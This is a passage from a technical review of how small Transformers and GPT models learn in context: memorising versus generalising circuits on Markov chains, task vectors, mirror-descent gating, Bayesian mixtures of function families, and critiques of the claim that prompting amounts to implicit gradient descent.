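The 2-Gen circuit is an induction head that averages over all its matches. In the trained network, information passes from one attention head to the other through the first MLP block, which the textbook version of the circuit does not require.

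Like an induction head, the 2-Mem circuit begins by copying the previous state, but it has no matching step. The first MLP block turns each neighbouring pair of states into a vector, λ. The second attention head averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP block, ψ, combines the average with the current state:

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and the prediction is ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Gibson and colleagues call this an encoder-pool-decoder circuit, and its encoder has to be nonlinear. If λ were the sum of one vector for the previous state and one for the current state, its average would depend only on how often each state occurred. The sticky and restless chains would then produce the same average in long sequences.

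The researchers traced the memorising circuits in a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 and 128 chains, they had to restore many more edges before the traced 2-Mem circuit performed well, so the three-part description is incomplete for those models. The experiments on φ described next still worked in them, however.

### The task vector

The average φ is a task vector, an internal activation that encodes which task the context comes from and steers the later layers. Gibson and colleagues tested this in the patching experiment described earlier by replacing the second attention head's output with its output for a sequence from another chain. The model then applied the other chain's transition matrix to the original sequence's current state.

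In the two-state example, suppose the original sequence comes from the sticky chain and ends in A. Patching in a task vector from the restless chain should raise the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.7, even if the restless sequence ended in B. The task vector therefore encodes which chain produced the sequence separately from the current state. A similar patch in the 1-Mem circuit, at the first attention head, also worked.

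Stored and estimated chains would both give this result, so the researchers trained linear decoders to read the chain's identity and the transition frequencies from the task vector. As a baseline, they built vectors designed to carry one kind of information and measured how much of the other those vectors contained by accident. For small enough K, the model's task vectors carried more information about the chain's identity than this baseline, but they never did so for the transition frequencies. The memorising models therefore seem to recognise chains, as the retrieval hypothesis predicts.

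But a task vector can also support generalisation. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that has the encoder, the average and the decoder but cannot form an induction head. When they trained it on very many chains and gave the task vector at least about 100 dimensions, enough for all the entries of a 10 × 10 matrix, it came close to 2-Gen on new chains. When trained on few chains, it memorised them even with a vector that large. Finding a task vector in a network is therefore not evidence that the network only retrieves stored tasks.

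### Paths as experts

Gibson and colleagues describe the formation of the induction head as a competition within a mixture of experts. They simplified the network to two attention layers and a weighted sum. Information can travel from the context to the output along four paths, and each path acts as an expert that predicts the next state:

π̂ = w_A x_N + w_B Σᵢ aᵢ xᵢ + w_C Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ + w_D Σᵢ bᵢ x̃ᵢ

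Here xᵢ is a list of ten numbers with a 1 for the state at position i and zeros elsewhere, and N is the final position. The final position's attention weights are aᵢ in the first layer and bᵢ in the second, and x̃ᵢ is the average that the first layer writes at position i. Expert A repeats the current state. Expert B averages over the context using the first layer's attention, C uses the second layer's, and D uses both in turn. The four expert weights are positive and add up to one.

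Attention is uniform at the start of training, so experts B, C and D all predict the state frequencies. Expert A repeats the current state, which works badly for these chains. Its weight w_A therefore soon falls to zero and the other three weights settle at a third each, which gives 1-Gen.

Two small statistical biases then lead the network towards the induction head. In a randomly drawn chain, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the one before the current state, so attending to the previous position helps a little. Another weak correlation favours matching the current state in the second layer. Both tendencies grow slowly until the softmax becomes sharp. The loss then drops suddenly, and nearly all the weight moves to expert C. Expert B causes most of the early shift towards the previous position, even though it is not part of the final solution.

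The researchers checked this account by randomly replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the first bias. As they had predicted, attention to the previous position then grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it. However, the theory's formula for how long the induction head takes to form failed for networks with rotary positional encoding, a common method of marking positions.

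The mixture in this model comes partly from its design, because the researchers replaced the final MLP block with a weighted sum. The model also covers only training on an unlimited supply of chains, so none of its four experts memorises.

### Why the leading circuit starves the other

To explain the choice between memorising and generalising, Gibson and colleagues use the weighted sum of two subcircuits introduced earlier, in which a has weight ϑ, b has weight 1 − ϑ, and training shifts weight towards the better predictor. Let π̂ and π̂_b be the probabilities that the whole network and subcircuit b give to the correct next state, so that the loss is −log π̂. If b has its own parameters, θ_b, their gradient is

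∂L/∂θ_b = −[(1 − ϑ)/π̂] × ∂π̂_b/∂θ_b

Suppose subcircuit a gives the correct state a probability of 0.5 and subcircuit b gives it 0.2. With equal weights, π̂ is 0.35 and the factor in square brackets is 0.5/0.35, or about 1.43. Once ϑ has risen to 0.9, π̂ is 0.47 and the factor is only 0.21, so b learns at about a seventh of its earlier rate. Subcircuit b might eventually have predicted better than a, but it now receives too little gradient to catch up. A small early lead can therefore determine which subcircuit dominates if ϑ changes faster than the subcircuits improve.

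In the Markov task, 1-Mem, which memorises the chains, competes with 2-Gen, which uses an induction head. The induction head takes about as long to form however many chains there are, while memorisation takes longer with more chains. The induction head should therefore form first above some number of chains, and the researchers found this threshold at K₁* ≈ 94. They also trained 64 networks on 94 chains, with different starting weights, and each one either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

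They then changed the speed of each competing circuit separately. To slow the induction head, they reduced the gradient on attention to the previous position to a tenth of normal, without changing the network's computation. This roughly doubled K₁*. To speed up memorisation, they gave the second MLP block a learned vector that identified the true chain, which raised K₁* about tenfold. Further checks confirmed that each intervention changed the speed of the intended circuit and had little effect on the other.

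The gradient experiment is the cleaner test because it changes how training proceeds without changing the available solutions or their quality. Naming the chain, by contrast, also makes memorisation more accurate, so some of the tenfold increase may come from a better final solution rather than a faster start. Both experiments support the idea of a race between circuits, but neither measures ϑ directly.

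### The limit near 7,000 chains

Winning the first race doesn't make 2-Gen permanent. Above K₁*, the network can still reduce its training loss by memorising, and for moderate K it eventually does. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of 2-Gen until the training loss fell below what 2-Gen can achieve. This time grew roughly as

1 / (K₂* − K)²

with K₂* ≈ 7,000, so halving the distance to the threshold makes memorisation take about four times as long. They also counted how many training chains each model predicted better than 2-Gen would. Beyond about 256 chains, the fraction fell steadily, and a straight line through the results reached zero near 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they come from different measurements and roughly agree.

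Unlike K₁*, this threshold seems to depend on capacity. In the reduced model without an induction head, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the corresponding threshold about tenfold, while adding one to the encoder made almost no difference. The hard part is apparently storing and retrieving the chain's transition probabilities, rather than recognising the chain.

The threshold in regression is more like K₂* than K₁*, because Raventós and colleagues defined it by whether further training moves the model towards memorisation. The threshold's dependence on model size in their smaller network is also consistent with a capacity limit.

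### A mixture without an input gate

ϑ and w_A to w_D are constant after training, so they make a weaker kind of mixture than an input-dependent gate would. A network with ϑ = 0.7 would give the same subcircuit 70% of the weight whether the sequence came from a familiar chain or a new one, although memorisation suits only the familiar chain. An input-dependent gate could use 2-Mem when the context matched a stored chain and 2-Gen otherwise.

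Models trained on more than about 256 chains beat 2-Gen on some training chains but not on others. A gate that recognised the stored chains could produce this pattern, but so could a constant weight on a memory that covers only some of the training chains.

The subcircuits are also less separate than the weighted sum implies, because they share attention heads. 1-Mem needs the first head to average over the whole sequence, while 2-Gen needs it to attend to the previous position. 2-Mem and 2-Gen similarly need conflicting attention patterns in the second head. With one head per layer, the network cannot fully implement both strategies in either pair at once, so the strategies compete for attention weights as well as for influence over the output.

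### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same changes without reference to circuits. They derive p, the memorising predictor's share in their formula, by treating training as a comparison between two hypotheses, where evidence accumulates gradually and complex solutions start at a disadvantage:

log[p / (1 − p)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the compressed size to a fitted power, β. The other fitted parameters, α and γ, describe how quickly evidence accumulates.

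Early in training, N is small and complexity dominates, so the model generalises. Later the loss advantage outweighs the complexity, and the model memorises. The changeover comes when the two terms are equal:

N* = [ΔC / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would quadruple the time to memorisation. More tasks increase ΔC, because the memorising predictor has to store them all. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that N* would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. They confirmed this in a simpler version of the Markov task, where each sequence consists of independent draws from one of several urns. Models with wider MLP blocks memorised more readily, which corresponded to a smaller complexity penalty in the formula.

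In the urn task, even models trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorisation. The researchers contrast this with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor. A very slow drift would be easy to miss in a finite training run. Gibson, Cui and Reddy found that memorisation times diverge near 7,000 chains, which suggests a real limit for a network of fixed size, but training alone cannot confirm that a model will never memorise.

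The two teams also disagree about whether to call the generalising models Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues say they are not Bayesian, because they depart from the optimal predictor for their training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same behaviour can be optimal for a learner that prefers simple solutions.

The gradient experiment on Markov chains is hard to explain by loss and complexity alone, because it doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation without changing the loss or complexity of the final solutions. The formula could fit this result by adjusting its fitted parameters, which depend on how the network learns, but it would not have predicted the change. The paper presenting the formula also acknowledges that compressed size is a crude measure of what is complex for a Transformer, and that it modelled only sequences from the training tasks.

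### Strategies that compete and cooperate

Strategies can help each other form as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* shows this in a two-layer, attention-only Transformer trained to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contains two labelled images and a third to classify, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either copy the label of the matching image or memorise the label of each class.

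The researchers separated these strategies by swapping the two labels in the prompt. If X normally had the label 24 and Y had 25, they gave X the label 25 and Y the label 24, then asked for X's label. A network that learns from the context answers 25, while one that relies on memory answers 24. The answers followed the context early in training but followed memory by the end.

The network's final strategy was an unexpected hybrid of memorisation and copying from context. The network had memorised which label belonged to the class, and its second-layer heads attended to that label in the prompt and copied it to the output. It could therefore give the correct label only if the prompt contained it, and accuracy was otherwise barely above chance.

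The network also used these heads for its earlier strategy. The researchers replaced the second-layer weights in checkpoints from throughout training with those from the end. For checkpoints after an initial period, this hardly changed the network's behaviour, even at the stage when it still learned from context. Freezing the first layer stopped the change of strategy. In the original training run, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the second layer kept copying labels.

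The shared layer explains why in-context learning appeared at all. When the researchers randomised the labels between prompts, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if they gave it the original network's second layer, taken at the end of training. Second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. A partly formed hybrid strategy can therefore provide a component that in-context learning needs, while a fully formed one has become too specialised.

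When two strategies share a component, progress on one can speed up the other, and removing one during training may not help the other. A race between separate subcircuits doesn't account for this. The study reproduces the pattern in a small mathematical model where each strategy needs three parts, two of them shared. One strategy is quicker to learn, the other has a slightly lower final loss, and a penalty prevents the model from keeping both strategies' separate parts. The quicker strategy rises first and then fades.

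Based on the model, the researchers also tried to make in-context learning last by removing the final advantage of memory. They made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one the network had to classify, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

### Which strategies are forms of optimisation?

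On Markov chains, 2-Gen makes nearly the same predictions as the learners in the earlier experiments on dynamical systems. Suppose the states are encoded as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. In the context A, B, A, B, A, B, A, state A has been followed by B three times and never by A. A least-squares fit from each state to the next divides these counts by three and predicts (0, 1), as does an induction head without smoothing. One gradient step from zero multiplies the counts by the step size η instead, giving (0, 3η). With this encoding, the methods always agree up to scale because distinct states have a dot product of zero.

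The layer in the one-step construction by von Oswald and colleagues is even wired similarly to an induction head, since both compare the current element with the element before each attended one. Markov chains therefore cannot show whether a network has a general fitting procedure or only a lookup circuit.

2-Gen is an inner learner, since it estimates transition probabilities that may never have occurred in training. Its smoothed estimate is also the exact minimum of a loss on the context,

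−Σ_τ (m_τ + 1) log q_τ

where m_τ counts how often state τ has followed the current state and q_τ is the probability assigned to it. But the circuit reaches this minimum by counting and averaging, without computing the loss or comparing candidates. It is as doubtful a case of optimisation as a closed-form least-squares solver. The same applies to 1-Gen, which fits a simpler model. Copying a label from a matching image involves no fit beyond the lookup itself.

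2-Mem could come closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search for candidates that score well on an explicit objective, even though the memorising strategies learn no new rule. The log-likelihood of a stored chain is a sum over neighbouring pairs, so a circuit that averages over pairs can compute it. In the two-state example, the average score per transition is log 0.1 = −2.30 for the sticky chain and log 0.7 = −0.36 for the restless one. A task vector containing both scores would rank the candidates explicitly, and the decoder would only have to favour the higher score. The decoding experiments by Gibson and colleagues show that the task vector identifies the chain, but not that it contains such scores. With 128 chains, a vector of 64 numbers could not give each chain its own entry, so the network would need a more compressed code.

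## Mixtures whose weights are inferred from the context

In the models of training on Markov chains, the mixture weights are the same for every prompt. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, by Francesco D'Angelo and Nicolas Flammarion, provides the closest evidence that training can also produce a context-dependent gate. They designed a three-layer Transformer that infers mixture weights from its context, then trained networks of the same depth and compared them with the design.

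### Tokens that depend on a hidden position

Each token in these sequences depends on one of the m tokens before it. A random draw decides how many places to look back, a number known as the lag. Lag 1 has probability λ₁, lag 2 has probability λ₂, and so on. The token at that lag then determines the next one through a transition matrix, π. If π(a, b) is the probability that b follows a, then

P(yₜ | earlier tokens) = λ₁π(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + … + λₘπ(yₜ₋ₘ, yₜ)

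This is a mixture of m experts, one for each lag. Each expert looks up a different token in the same table, π. All sequences share π, so a network can store it during training. The weights λ₁ to λₘ are new for each sequence, drawn uniformly from all sets of positive weights that sum to one, and the network has to infer them from the context.

The experiments used five possible tokens and three to five lags. With four lags, the data source has 23 free parameters, while a full table of what follows every combination of four tokens would need 2,500. D'Angelo and Flammarion argue that language models are in a similar situation, since they cannot memorise what follows every long phrase but could store short-range statistics and reweight them in context.

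### Mirror descent on the weights

A natural way to infer the weights is to adjust them until they make the observed sequence as probable as possible. Ordinary gradient steps are awkward here because they add something to each weight, and the results may be negative or fail to sum to one. Mirror descent avoids this by measuring the size of a step in a way that suits the constraint. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions through the logarithm of their ratio. The resulting update multiplies each weight instead of adding to it:

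new λ_g = λ_g exp(ηG_g) / Σ_h λ_h exp(ηG_h)

G_g is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to λ_g, and η is the step size. The exponentials keep the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to one.

A lag's responsibility for a token is the probability that the lag produced that token, if all lags were equally likely beforehand. When the weights start out equal, the slope G_g is m times the sum of lag g's responsibilities over the sequence. One step of mirror descent from these weights therefore gives a softmax of the summed responsibilities, and attention layers already compute softmaxes.

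Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, each of which persists with probability 0.9. The context is 1, 2, 1, 2, and there are two lags, each with a starting weight of 0.5. For the third token, a 1, the token one place back is a 2, which becomes a 1 with probability 0.1, and the token two places back is a 1, which stays a 1 with probability 0.9. The responsibilities are therefore 0.1 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2, and they are the same for the fourth token. Dividing each responsibility by the weight of 0.5 and summing over the two tokens gives log-likelihood slopes of 0.4 and 3.6. With a step size of 1, an ordinary gradient step would change the weights to 0.9 and 4.1, which don't sum to 1, while mirror descent changes them to 0.04 and 0.96, which do.

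### Responsibilities, averages and a gate

D'Angelo and Flammarion's design needs one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. In the first layer, each position attends only to the m positions before it, and each score is the logarithm of the transition probability from that earlier token to the current one. The softmax undoes the logarithm and divides by the sum of the probabilities, so the attention weights are exactly the responsibilities. The layer then writes each lag's responsibility into a separate slot of the residual stream.

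The second layer averages these slots over all positions that have at least m predecessors. The third layer is the gate. At the final position, it scores each of the last m tokens by multiplying the average responsibility of that token's lag by a trained scale, β. The softmax of these scores gives the mixture weights, which the layer uses as its attention weights. A final matrix containing π turns the weighted tokens into a prediction.

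For the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2 and a scale of 4, the calculation is:

| Stage | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: responsibility for the third token | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 1: responsibility for the fourth token | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2: average responsibility | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 3: weight after the softmax | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Probability that the next state is 1, from this lag alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |

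The network predicts state 1 with probability 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.87.

That is too confident for a context with only two informative tokens. The Bayes-optimal predictor gives lag 2 a weight of 0.72 and predicts state 1 with probability 0.68. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step of mirror descent with step size 1/(m + 1) approximates the Bayesian answer when the evidence is weak. In the example, this step size is 1/3, which corresponds to a scale of 4/3 and gives lag 2 a weight of 0.74. Further steps of the same size would make the prediction worse, because they raise the weight to 0.86, then 0.92, and eventually towards 1, the weight that makes the context most probable.

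Long sequences cause the opposite problem. The slope grows with the number of tokens, so in theory the step size should shrink in proportion, which the averaging in the second layer achieves. But the gate's weights then stop moving closer to 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates. If a very long sequence in the two-state example always uses lag 2, the average responsibility of that lag settles at 0.66, because many tokens fit both lags equally well. A scale of 4 turns this into a weight of 0.78, when the correct weight is 1. If the sequence always uses lag 1, that lag gets a weight of only 0.56. Raising the scale to 40 brings these weights to nearly 1 and 0.93, but it also gives lag 2 a weight of 0.96 when the correct value is 0.75, so no single scale is right for every sequence.

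### How the trained networks compared

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. Some networks stored each layer's output in separate coordinates to simplify analysis, and others had ordinary query, key and value matrices. Both kinds predicted about as well as the hand-built network and the one-step estimator at each sequence length. Like the one-step estimator, they were close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on short sequences but predicted less accurately than it on long ones.

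The hand-built network and the trained networks fall short by the same amount, which is useful evidence because nothing in the comparison forced them to match. The researchers had tuned the scale of the hand-built network to approximate the Bayesian answer, not to imitate the trained networks.

The trained networks also had high and low attention weights in the same places as the hand-built network, including the diagonal bands that the lags produce. After a softmax, the first layer's attention matrix closely resembled the true transition matrix π. This resemblance is more specific evidence for the design than the match in predictions, because a network could predict well without storing π there.

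An attention pattern can still be misleading evidence of what a head does. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes experiments in which removing attention heads from language models distinguished heads that supported a behaviour from those that only had the expected pattern. This is less of a concern for a network with only three heads, where information has few other routes to the output. But D'Angelo and Flammarion did not report testing whether changing the gate's weights changed the prediction as the design requires.

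Deeper networks did better. A five-layer network's accuracy closely followed that of two steps of mirror descent, and on long sequences some training runs did slightly better than two steps. The researchers present this only as a comparison of performance. Three layers are enough for one step, but the researchers did not construct a network that performs two, so it isn't clear how five layers would do so.

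The specific algorithm is also less certain than the general method. Expectation-maximisation, a standard alternative for mixture models, would use the average responsibilities as the new weights, here 0.1 and 0.9. When the evidence is weak, this gives nearly the same weights as a mirror descent step whose scale equals the number of lags. The architecture makes mirror descent more likely, because a softmax would reproduce expectation-maximisation only if its scores were the logarithms of the average responsibilities, and no component of the design computes those logarithms.

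Two features of the training helped produce this clean result. First, the networks had no output softmax and were trained on squared error. A mixture adds probabilities, but the usual output softmax takes scores on a logarithmic scale, so the network would have needed to compute a logarithm. An MLP block could learn to do this, but it would make the network harder to interpret. Second, the loss covered only the last token of each sequence, because training at every position would have forced the network to use one scale for contexts of every length. Ordinary next-token prediction has neither feature, and D'Angelo and Flammarion left networks with MLP blocks and the usual loss to future work.

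### A learner in the gate

This network fits only its mixture weights to the context. The experts learn nothing from the prompt, since each just looks up one row of a stored table. The optimiser, if it can be called one, is therefore in the gate. The gate improves an explicit objective, the log-likelihood of the context, but it takes only a single step from a fixed start, so whether it counts as an optimiser is as doubtful as it is for one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem.

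The experts are also hardly separate in the hand-built network, where the third layer averages the last m tokens and then applies the table once to the result. This gives the same answer as combining m separate predictions, but the network never computes those predictions. We can equally well describe the network as a single inner learner that estimates m parameters.

Swapping the gate between sequences would test whether trained networks work this way. For the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, replacing the third layer's attention weights with those from another sequence (0.96 for lag 1 and 0.04 for lag 2) should lower the probability of state 1 from 0.87 to 0.13. A second test is possible because the design stores the transition matrix twice. Changing the copy in the first layer should alter only the weight on each lag, while changing the copy in the output matrix should alter only what each lag predicts.

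### Experts that are stored regression rules

The experts in Pathak and colleagues' study are also stored, but each is a different linear rule. The trained networks predicted much like a posterior-weighted average of these rules.

Pathak and colleagues also prove that a Transformer can compute this average exactly. Their construction computes the error of every stored rule on every example, then sums the squared errors for each rule. A softmax turns these totals, suitably scaled, into the posterior weights. The network then multiplies each rule's prediction for the new input by its weight and adds the results. Unlike the design for lags, this network contains separate experts, because it computes each rule's prediction separately before the gate combines them.

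It is unclear whether trained networks do the same. Pathak and colleagues compared their Transformers with several versions of the posterior average on 20-dimensional data with 5 to 30 rules. Some versions used the true rules, and others used rules that standard algorithms had estimated from data. In every setting, the networks' predictions were closest to those of the version with the true rules. The networks must therefore have learned accurate information about the rules, but the researchers left open how far the networks store the rules explicitly.

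The networks tolerated test inputs at half or twice the usual scale to some extent, but not at three times. The exact posterior average was less sensitive to input scale, so the networks approximate it only near their training data. Rescaling the rules or shifting them slightly affected the networks and the exact average similarly, as one would expect of a predictor built around particular rules.

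All this evidence comes from outputs, which cannot distinguish separate experts from one averaged rule. To find the experts inside the network, one could try to remove a single rule before the gate. In the earlier example with stored multipliers of 2 and 3, the weights were 0.62 and 0.38, and the prediction for an input of 3 was 7.13. Removing the multiplier 2 should make the gate give all its weight to the multiplier 3, which would change the prediction to 9. Predictions for prompts that clearly follow the multiplier 3 should hardly change.

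### Families of functions

In other experiments the experts have to learn as well. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained Transformers on mixed families of functions. For each prompt, they first drew a family, such as linear functions or decision trees, and then a function from it. The best prediction is

M(C, x) = β₁M₁(C, x) + … + β_mM_m(C, x)

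where Mᵢ is the best prediction for someone who knows that the function comes from family i, and βᵢ is the probability of that family given the context, C. Each Mᵢ must fit its own kind of function to the examples, so this formula is a mixture of inner learners in the full sense.

The researchers' most precise test used two families of linear rules with ten coefficients. The first coefficient was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard Gaussian distribution in both. To find the rule the network had inferred from a prompt, they collected its predictions on 20 further inputs and solved for the coefficients that would produce them. These coefficients were almost identical to those of the Bayesian mixture at every prompt length.

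An example with two coefficients shows why this is informative. Suppose the context contains only one example, with input (1, 1) and target 0.2. The coefficients would be (3, −2.8) under the first family and (−3, 3.2) under the second. The first family is more probable because −2.8 is closer to zero than 3.2, and it gets a weight of 0.77. The averaged coefficients are (1.61, −1.41). No training rule had a first coefficient of 1.61, so a network that chose one family and then fitted a rule within it would not produce this answer.

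Panwar and colleagues conclude that a Transformer does not need to recognise the task before solving it, because the formula combines the two steps. They contrast this with *Transformers as Statisticians*, in which a network selects an algorithm. Their results are good evidence against hard selection when the context is ambiguous. But the results concern the function that the network computes, and it could compute the same function by identifying the families in one layer and combining their fits in another.

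The match does not imply two learners either, because a single regression can give the same answer in this example. It would set the first coefficient to 3 × (0.77 − 0.23), or about 1.61, and then fit the second to what remains. A network with two learners would contain two estimates of the second coefficient, −2.8 and 3.2. Raising the first estimate by 1 inside the network should raise the averaged coefficient by 0.77, and raising the second estimate by 1 should raise it by 0.23. Panwar and colleagues recovered the coefficients from outputs alone, so their experiment could not have detected this difference.

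Other mixtures, including ones with small neural networks and decision trees, gave similar results. A network trained on a mixture performed about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. The mix of families can also create a preference for simple functions. A network trained on ten families of waves, with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10, preferred low frequencies when it had seen only a few examples, because every family contained frequency 1 but only one contained frequency 10. A network trained only on the family with maximum frequency 10 had no such preference.

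With enough training families, the mixture formula no longer describes the networks' behaviour. In another experiment, each family used a different set of 10 out of 55 products of input coordinates, chosen from about 29 billion possible sets. Networks trained on 10 of these sets did badly on functions from other sets. As the number of training sets rose towards 5,000, the networks became equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar sets and behaved much like the lasso applied to all 55 products. A Bayesian mixture of the training families would have given no weight to an unfamiliar set. The networks therefore went from something like a mixture of many specialised learners to something like one general learner, and their accuracy on the training families fell as a result.

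### Looking for several fits inside one network

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, looked inside the networks. In their data, a fixed neural network, Φ, first transforms the input, and a new linear rule then produces the target:

y = w · Φ(x) + noise

As with the nonlinear sequences studied by von Oswald and colleagues, a Transformer can store the fixed part and fit only w from the examples. The best method is ridge regression on the transformed inputs, and the trained 12-layer Transformers came close to it.

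Linear probes suggested that the networks perform different steps at different layers. In one network, whose data used a four-layer Φ, the probes found the transformed inputs at layer 5 and copies of them beside the targets at layer 6. The prediction then improved steadily from layer 7 on. The researchers also trained networks on plain sequences in which each element depended on the previous three. The probes again found the two kinds of copying that the theory requires, first of earlier elements and then of the transformed vector from the previous position.

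Guo and colleagues tested the upper layers separately with an experiment they call pasting. They froze layers 5 to 12 of a trained network and gave them ordinary linear regression problems that involved no Φ. Since these layers need inputs in the format that the lower layers produce, they trained a small new layer to convert the data. The combination was nearly optimal. A single-layer Transformer trained by itself did no better than always predicting zero, so the frozen layers must have done most of the fitting. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that part of the network can solve regression problems without the rest.

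They then trained networks on three or six different versions of Φ, with each prompt using only one. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task is a mixture of experts. It fits a separate ridge regression to the prompt for each version and weights their predictions by how well each has predicted the targets so far. The trained networks came close to this optimum, though not as close as those trained with a single Φ.

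With three versions and little noise, probes for the three ridge predictions began to improve at layer 4, and the gate's weights became much easier to read at layer 10. In the last layer, the prediction for a given version was easy to read only on prompts that used that version. With more noise, all three predictions were still readable in that layer. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the low-noise networks leave the unselected fits unfinished, while the high-noise networks complete every fit and then select among them.

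Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding several inner learners in one network, because the probes found traces of both the experts and the gate, in a sensible order. However, the researchers did the pasting experiment only on a network trained with a single Φ. They used only probes on the mixtures, and the probe results cannot rule out a single learner. Guo and colleagues note that the problem is equivalent to one regression on all the transformed inputs joined together, where only one group of coefficients can be nonzero. A single fit that gradually suppressed the wrong groups might also leave the three predictions readable before it finished.

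### Changing one expert at a time

Probing answers only a correlational question, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) instead uses activation patching on a model that seems to use several methods on algebra problems. The researchers tested four of them, including copying an earlier answer and recognising an identity element. For each, they built pairs of sequences that differed in a relevant way and patched an attention head's activation from one into the other. They then measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

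indirect effect = P(answer, with the patch) − P(answer, without it)

A similar experiment on Guo and colleagues' networks could show whether the three fits are real parts of the computation. Suppose the fits predict 2, 5 and 8 for the new input, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so that the output is 3.2. The experimenter would use the probes to find the direction that encodes the second prediction and change it from 5 to 10 at the final input only. The gate's weights should stay the same because the earlier examples are unchanged. In a mixture, the output should rise by 0.2 × 5 = 1, to 4.2. A network that had already selected the first fit would output 2 both before and after the change. If the direction were a by-product of a single joint fit, there would be no reason to expect the output to change in proportion to the weight read by the probe.

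Repeating the change at different layers would also test the two conjectures. If the low-noise networks drop losing fits early, changing a losing fit should have less and less effect as the layers approach the tenth. If the high-noise networks complete every fit before selecting among them, the change should still alter the fit's own prediction in late layers, even on prompts where the gate eventually gives that fit almost no weight.

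## Whether the findings carry over to language models

The networks examined so far were mostly small and were trained on data generated from known rules. Language models learn from text, for which nobody can write down the best predictor to compare with the model. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, nevertheless argued that GPT models perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompts.

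### Attention as a change in the weights

Gradient descent on a linear layer changes its output in the same way as adding linear attention, with past inputs as keys and scaled errors as values. The one-step construction relies on this equivalence, and Dai and colleagues apply it in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the contribution of the demonstrations, which are the worked examples in the prompt:

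(W_zero + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Here W_zero is the matrix the head would apply without demonstrations, vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of the i-th demonstration token, and q is the current query. The demonstrations therefore act like a change in the weights. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning (fine-tuning means training a model's weights further on new examples).

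However, the formula holds for any keys and values, whereas a gradient step on the squared error needs values that measure error. Suppose that the initial weight is 3 and the demonstration pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The prediction is already correct, so a gradient step changes nothing. An attention head with key 2 and value 6 would add 12 to the weight and predict 30 for the same input. Both updates fit the formula, but only the gradient step would count as learning from the demonstration.

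### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

The case therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Fine-tuning took one step per demonstration, in the same order, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

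Prompting corrected 86% of the test examples that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because prompting was usually more accurate overall. On one sentiment dataset, prompting corrected 92% of these examples in the smaller model, but it also answered 93% of all examples correctly.

The researchers also measured how prompting and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two changes. A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes. These values are well above chance, but a cosine of 0.2 is still an angle of 78°. Critics objected that random changes are a weak baseline, because prompting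 and fine-tuning both improve the answers and so may have similar effects even if their mechanisms differ.

As a further test, Dai and colleagues added a momentum term to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent, which carries over part of the previous steps. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the term is a running average of value vectors that favours recent tokens, which can help a language model for other reasons.

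Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with better controls and found a flaw in the cosine measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before computing the changes. Suppose that the original output, z, has length 1, and that r and r′ are random changes with squared length 3, perpendicular to z and to each other. The new outputs both have length 2, so after rescaling the changes become

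(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4 even though r and r′ are unrelated. This is higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

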